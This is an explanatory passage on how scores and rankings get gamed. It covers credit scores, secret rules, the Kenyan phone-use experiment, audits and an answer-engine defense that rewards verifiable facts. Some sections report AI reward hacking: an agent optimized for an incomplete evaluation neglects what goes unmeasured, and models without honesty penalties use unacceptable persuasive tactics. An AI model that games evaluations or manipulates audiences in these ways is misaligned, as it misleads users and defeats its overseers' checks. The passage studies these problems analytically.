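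This burden can fall unevenly. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so a higher threshold would leave deserving black borrowers further below it on average. Even groups that start with the same scores can differ in how easily they raise them. Wealthy social media users, for example, can buy followers, while others have to attract them. If gaming the score takes one group twice as much money or effort as another, its burden is twice as large, and the gap widens whenever the standard rises.

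Milli and colleagues suggest choosing a standard between the original and the most accurate one, depending on how much the burden matters. They also suggest raising it gradually, because people need time to learn how to game a new rule. Spotify's minimum number of plays for royalties involves a similar tradeoff between deterring fraud and paying little-known musicians.

### Secret and published rules

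Hiding the formula to prevent gaming can make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the *price of opacity* as the error under a secret rule minus the error under a published one, and gives conditions under which this price is positive, meaning that publishing the rule makes decisions more accurate. In the example above, an account that starts at 52 and doesn't know that the standard has risen to 60 won't add the 8 points it needs, so the platform will reject an account it wanted to promote.

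Some people also usually learn more about a secret scoring rule than others. People may infer the rule from the scores of others like themselves, and *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes research on how unequal access to such examples leads to unfair decisions. Software can also learn about hidden rules. Language models that Mordo and colleagues trained on one public ranker kept some of their advantage on rankers that were not used in training.

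The best evidence on the harm done by publishing a rule comes from Kenya. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that recorded how 1,557 people used their phones, much as digital lenders do when deciding whom to lend to. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week if the app guessed from their phone use that they had a high income. The researchers varied how much participants knew about the rule behind the guess.

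The researchers first measured how easy each behavior was to fake by paying people to change one behavior at a time. Each additional cent offered per text message led to about 25 more texts a week, while the same payment per person called during working hours led to calls to only 0.5 more people. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to manipulate than measures of variation. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

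The researchers built a rule that took these costs into account. When the rule was published, standard methods lost an average of 23% of their predictive performance, while the new method lost only about 8%. Keeping a rule secret and retraining it regularly, a common practice in industry, sometimes worked badly in their simulations and did not always settle.

The experiment is a limited guide to shared scores. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income even before anyone gamed it. Participants did not compete for a fixed prize, and they had a week to respond without an AI agent's help. Björkegren and colleagues have since given the paper a more modest title, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

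### Raising the cost of gaming

In Frankel and Kartik's model, making a score harder to game always makes it more useful. The table extends the earlier example and assumes that the metric owner commits to the best weight in each case.

| Cost of gaming | Best weight on the score | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| As before | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Twice as much | 0.77 | 0.14 |

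Cheap AI tools move a score toward the top row, and even the best weight does not fully compensate for that shift. Identity checks and limits on the number of entries can move the score back.

However, a small increase in the cost of gaming may only add to the waste. If gaming cost each of the ten websites 6 instead of 5, they would all still do it and waste 60 in total instead of 50. Only a much higher cost would stop them.

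Entry fees can deter honest entrants as well as spammers. If a music service charged $1 per track, it would deter someone with 1,000 spam tracks that each earned 50 cents, but also a hobbyist whose only song earned 80 cents. Requiring proof of purchase for a review avoids this problem, since a genuine customer has already paid for the product.

### Audits that affect nobody's rank

To check whether a score still tracks quality, a metric owner needs a separate measure of quality that competitors have no reason to raise. Wang and Huang (2026) prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an agent optimized for an incomplete evaluation will generally put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out, and the score itself will not show this neglect.

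Suppose an agent divides its effort between clear writing, which a leaderboard measures, and accuracy, which it does not. Users value both equally, and each improves with the square root of the effort spent on it. If training weights the leaderboard score and the value to users equally, the agent will spend 80% of its effort on clarity, although an even split would be best for users. Compared with an even split, clarity and therefore the leaderboard score are 26% higher, accuracy is 37% lower, and the total value to users is 5% lower.

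An audit of accuracy would catch this and would not need to be large. Suppose expert reviewers rated 200 randomly chosen pages each year, and the correlation between their ratings and the search engine's score fell from 0.71 to 0.45. Each estimate would have a standard error of about 0.04 to 0.06, so the drop would be clear. Detecting a change as small as the 0.068 average decline in the CHASE simulation would take nearly 2,000 pages per audit.

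The audit results are hard to act on. If the engine demoted pages that failed the audit, owners would start to optimize for the audit as well. The engine can avoid this by using the audit only to decide how much weight to give the score, but then an audited page that is plainly bad keeps its rank. Audits also can't cover everything. Wang and Huang point out that quality has more dimensions when an agent uses more tools, because tools can also fail in combination. Going from ten tools to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

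### Rewarding verifiable facts in answer engines

These proposals mostly limit the rewards of gaming. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (August 2026), Xu, Guo and Xiong instead try to increase the rewards for useful edits. They simulate a repeated game between an answer engine and a supplier of web pages. In each round, the supplier sees the engine's current defense and rewrites some of its pages to win more citations. The engine sees the pages before and after the rewrite, infers which tricks the supplier is using, and updates its defense.

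Under an ordinary defense, which warned the model about suspicious pages, pages were full of unsupported claims after five rounds of rewriting. In the researchers' mathematical model, when good pages use the same formatting and phrasing as manipulative ones, penalizing that style also penalizes the good pages, so the engine's best response is a milder penalty. This may be one reason such defenses weaken.

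The researchers' alternative subtracts a credit from each page's penalty:

suspicion = (match with known tricks × size of the edit) − credit for verifiable facts.

A rewrite earns credit, up to a limit, for each fact it makes more prominent, provided the previous version of the page supports that fact. A page about earphones could earn credit for highlighting an eight-hour battery life, but not for adding "industry-leading". The engine then places less suspicious pages earlier in the model's context, without removing any.

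The researchers tested the method with three sets of queries and three answer models. The table gives the results after five rounds for shopping queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first column shows what share of their visibility the rewritten pages lost to the defense, and the second compares their final visibility with that of the original pages. A language model rated quality from 0 to 1.

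| Defense | Visibility removed | Change from original visibility | Sum | Quality of rewritten pages | Quality of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.7 | 0.724 | 0.506 |
| Remove suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −0.6 | 0.741 | 0.515 |
| Filter out typical GEO phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 | 0.726 | 0.515 |
| Reward verifiable facts | 14.4% | +2.2% | 16.6 | 0.760 | 0.520 |

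Xu and colleagues use the sum of the first two columns as their main result. The reward had the highest sum in all nine combinations of queries and model, beating the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points.

This sum is a poor measure of what users gain. It equals the share of visibility that remains after the defense multiplied by the visibility the rewrites would have gained without it. Most of the difference in the sum comes from the second factor, which is about 19% for rewrites made under the reward and less than 1% for those made under the warning. The quality ratings are more relevant, and they improved less, from 0.506 to 0.520 for answers.

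Other tests help show why the method works. Without the penalty, the supplier collected credit and kept manipulating. The advantage disappeared when the engine passed the fact checks to the model as text but did not reorder the pages. Telling the supplier the exact rule reduced the sum but left it well above the result for warnings, so the method does not depend on secrecy.

The reward depends on whether the previous version of a page supports a claim, so an old false claim can earn credit, while a true one that the supplier has just added cannot. A new page has no previous version, so it can't earn the reward at all. When the researchers also accepted outside evidence, a supplier that created its own supporting page got more fabricated claims past the check. The study models one engine and one group of suppliers, so it does not show what happens when rival suppliers all learn to collect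 the same credit.

### Restraint among the optimizers

Competitors could also agree to stop gaming the ranking, or AI developers could train their models not to do it. But a competitor that stops alone earns less. When nine of the ten websites gamed the ranking, the one that abstained earned 3.6, and it would have earned 5 if it had joined them.

Training for honesty can create a similar disadvantage. In the courtroom experiment by Wei and colleagues, models that lost points for unacceptable tactics became much less persuasive than models trained without penalties. A company whose model avoided these tactics would probably lose to one whose model used them, at least where the audience couldn't check the claims. Tannenbaum's sales agent lost little in simulated sales when it followed limits on false claims, so the disadvantage may be smaller in some markets.

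Restraint is easier if many competitors adopt it together. Most of the widely used AI agents run on models from three developers, so a change by those three could affect most of a market at once. But companies can train open models themselves, as El and Zou did. A few unrestrained competitors would gain the most when everyone else held back.

Repeated competition offers another route, because cheating today can bring retaliation tomorrow. Suppose the ten websites all abstain until one of them games the ranking, after which they all game it forever. A site that cheats earns 20 once and 5 in every later round, instead of a steady 10. If it values each round at δ (delta) times the one before, abstaining is at least as good when

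10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 20 + 5δ / (1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least two thirds. If the others take two rounds to notice, δ has to be at least 0.82. Spammers who expect to abandon a website within weeks care much less than that about the future.

A larger market makes cheating harder to notice. With ten sites, one cheating site lowers the income of each of the others by 1.7 out of 10. With 100 sites and the same average income, the loss is only 0.2, which could easily be a normal fluctuation. Retaliation also punishes honest sites along with the cheating one, and newcomers may never have accepted the arrangement.

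Little evidence shows whether optimizers would cooperate in this way, and Martinez lists experiments with several competing actors as future work. The clearest examples of restraint come from sellers who match each other's prices, at their customers' expense.

### When the metric owner profits from a bad score

All of these remedies assume that the metric owner wants an accurate score. Amazon earns a commission on sales that fake reviews bring in, social media companies sell advertising alongside posts that hold people's attention, and Arena earns money from developers it ranks. Each also has a reason to keep its users' trust, but the benefits of that trust may take longer to arrive.

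In the simulation by Gandhi and colleagues, deleting every fake review reduced Amazon's commission income by 0.8% until shoppers regained trust, then raised it by 1%. If trust returned all at once after two years, Amazon would need another 1.6 years to recover the lost income. A manager who looked only three years ahead would therefore not delete the reviews.

Xu and colleagues found a similar conflict in their answer-engine study. Removing suspicious pages scored better than rewarding facts when they gave immediate suppression more than about 1.5 times as much weight as suppliers' visibility. Removing the pages would protect today's answers but halve suppliers' visibility, leaving suppliers less reason to write the pages that future answers would depend on.

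A metric owner can also improve its own results while leaving other people worse off, as with the higher standard in Milli and colleagues' model and strict admission in Liu and colleagues'. An owner that judged a remedy only by how accurate its score was would miss that harm.
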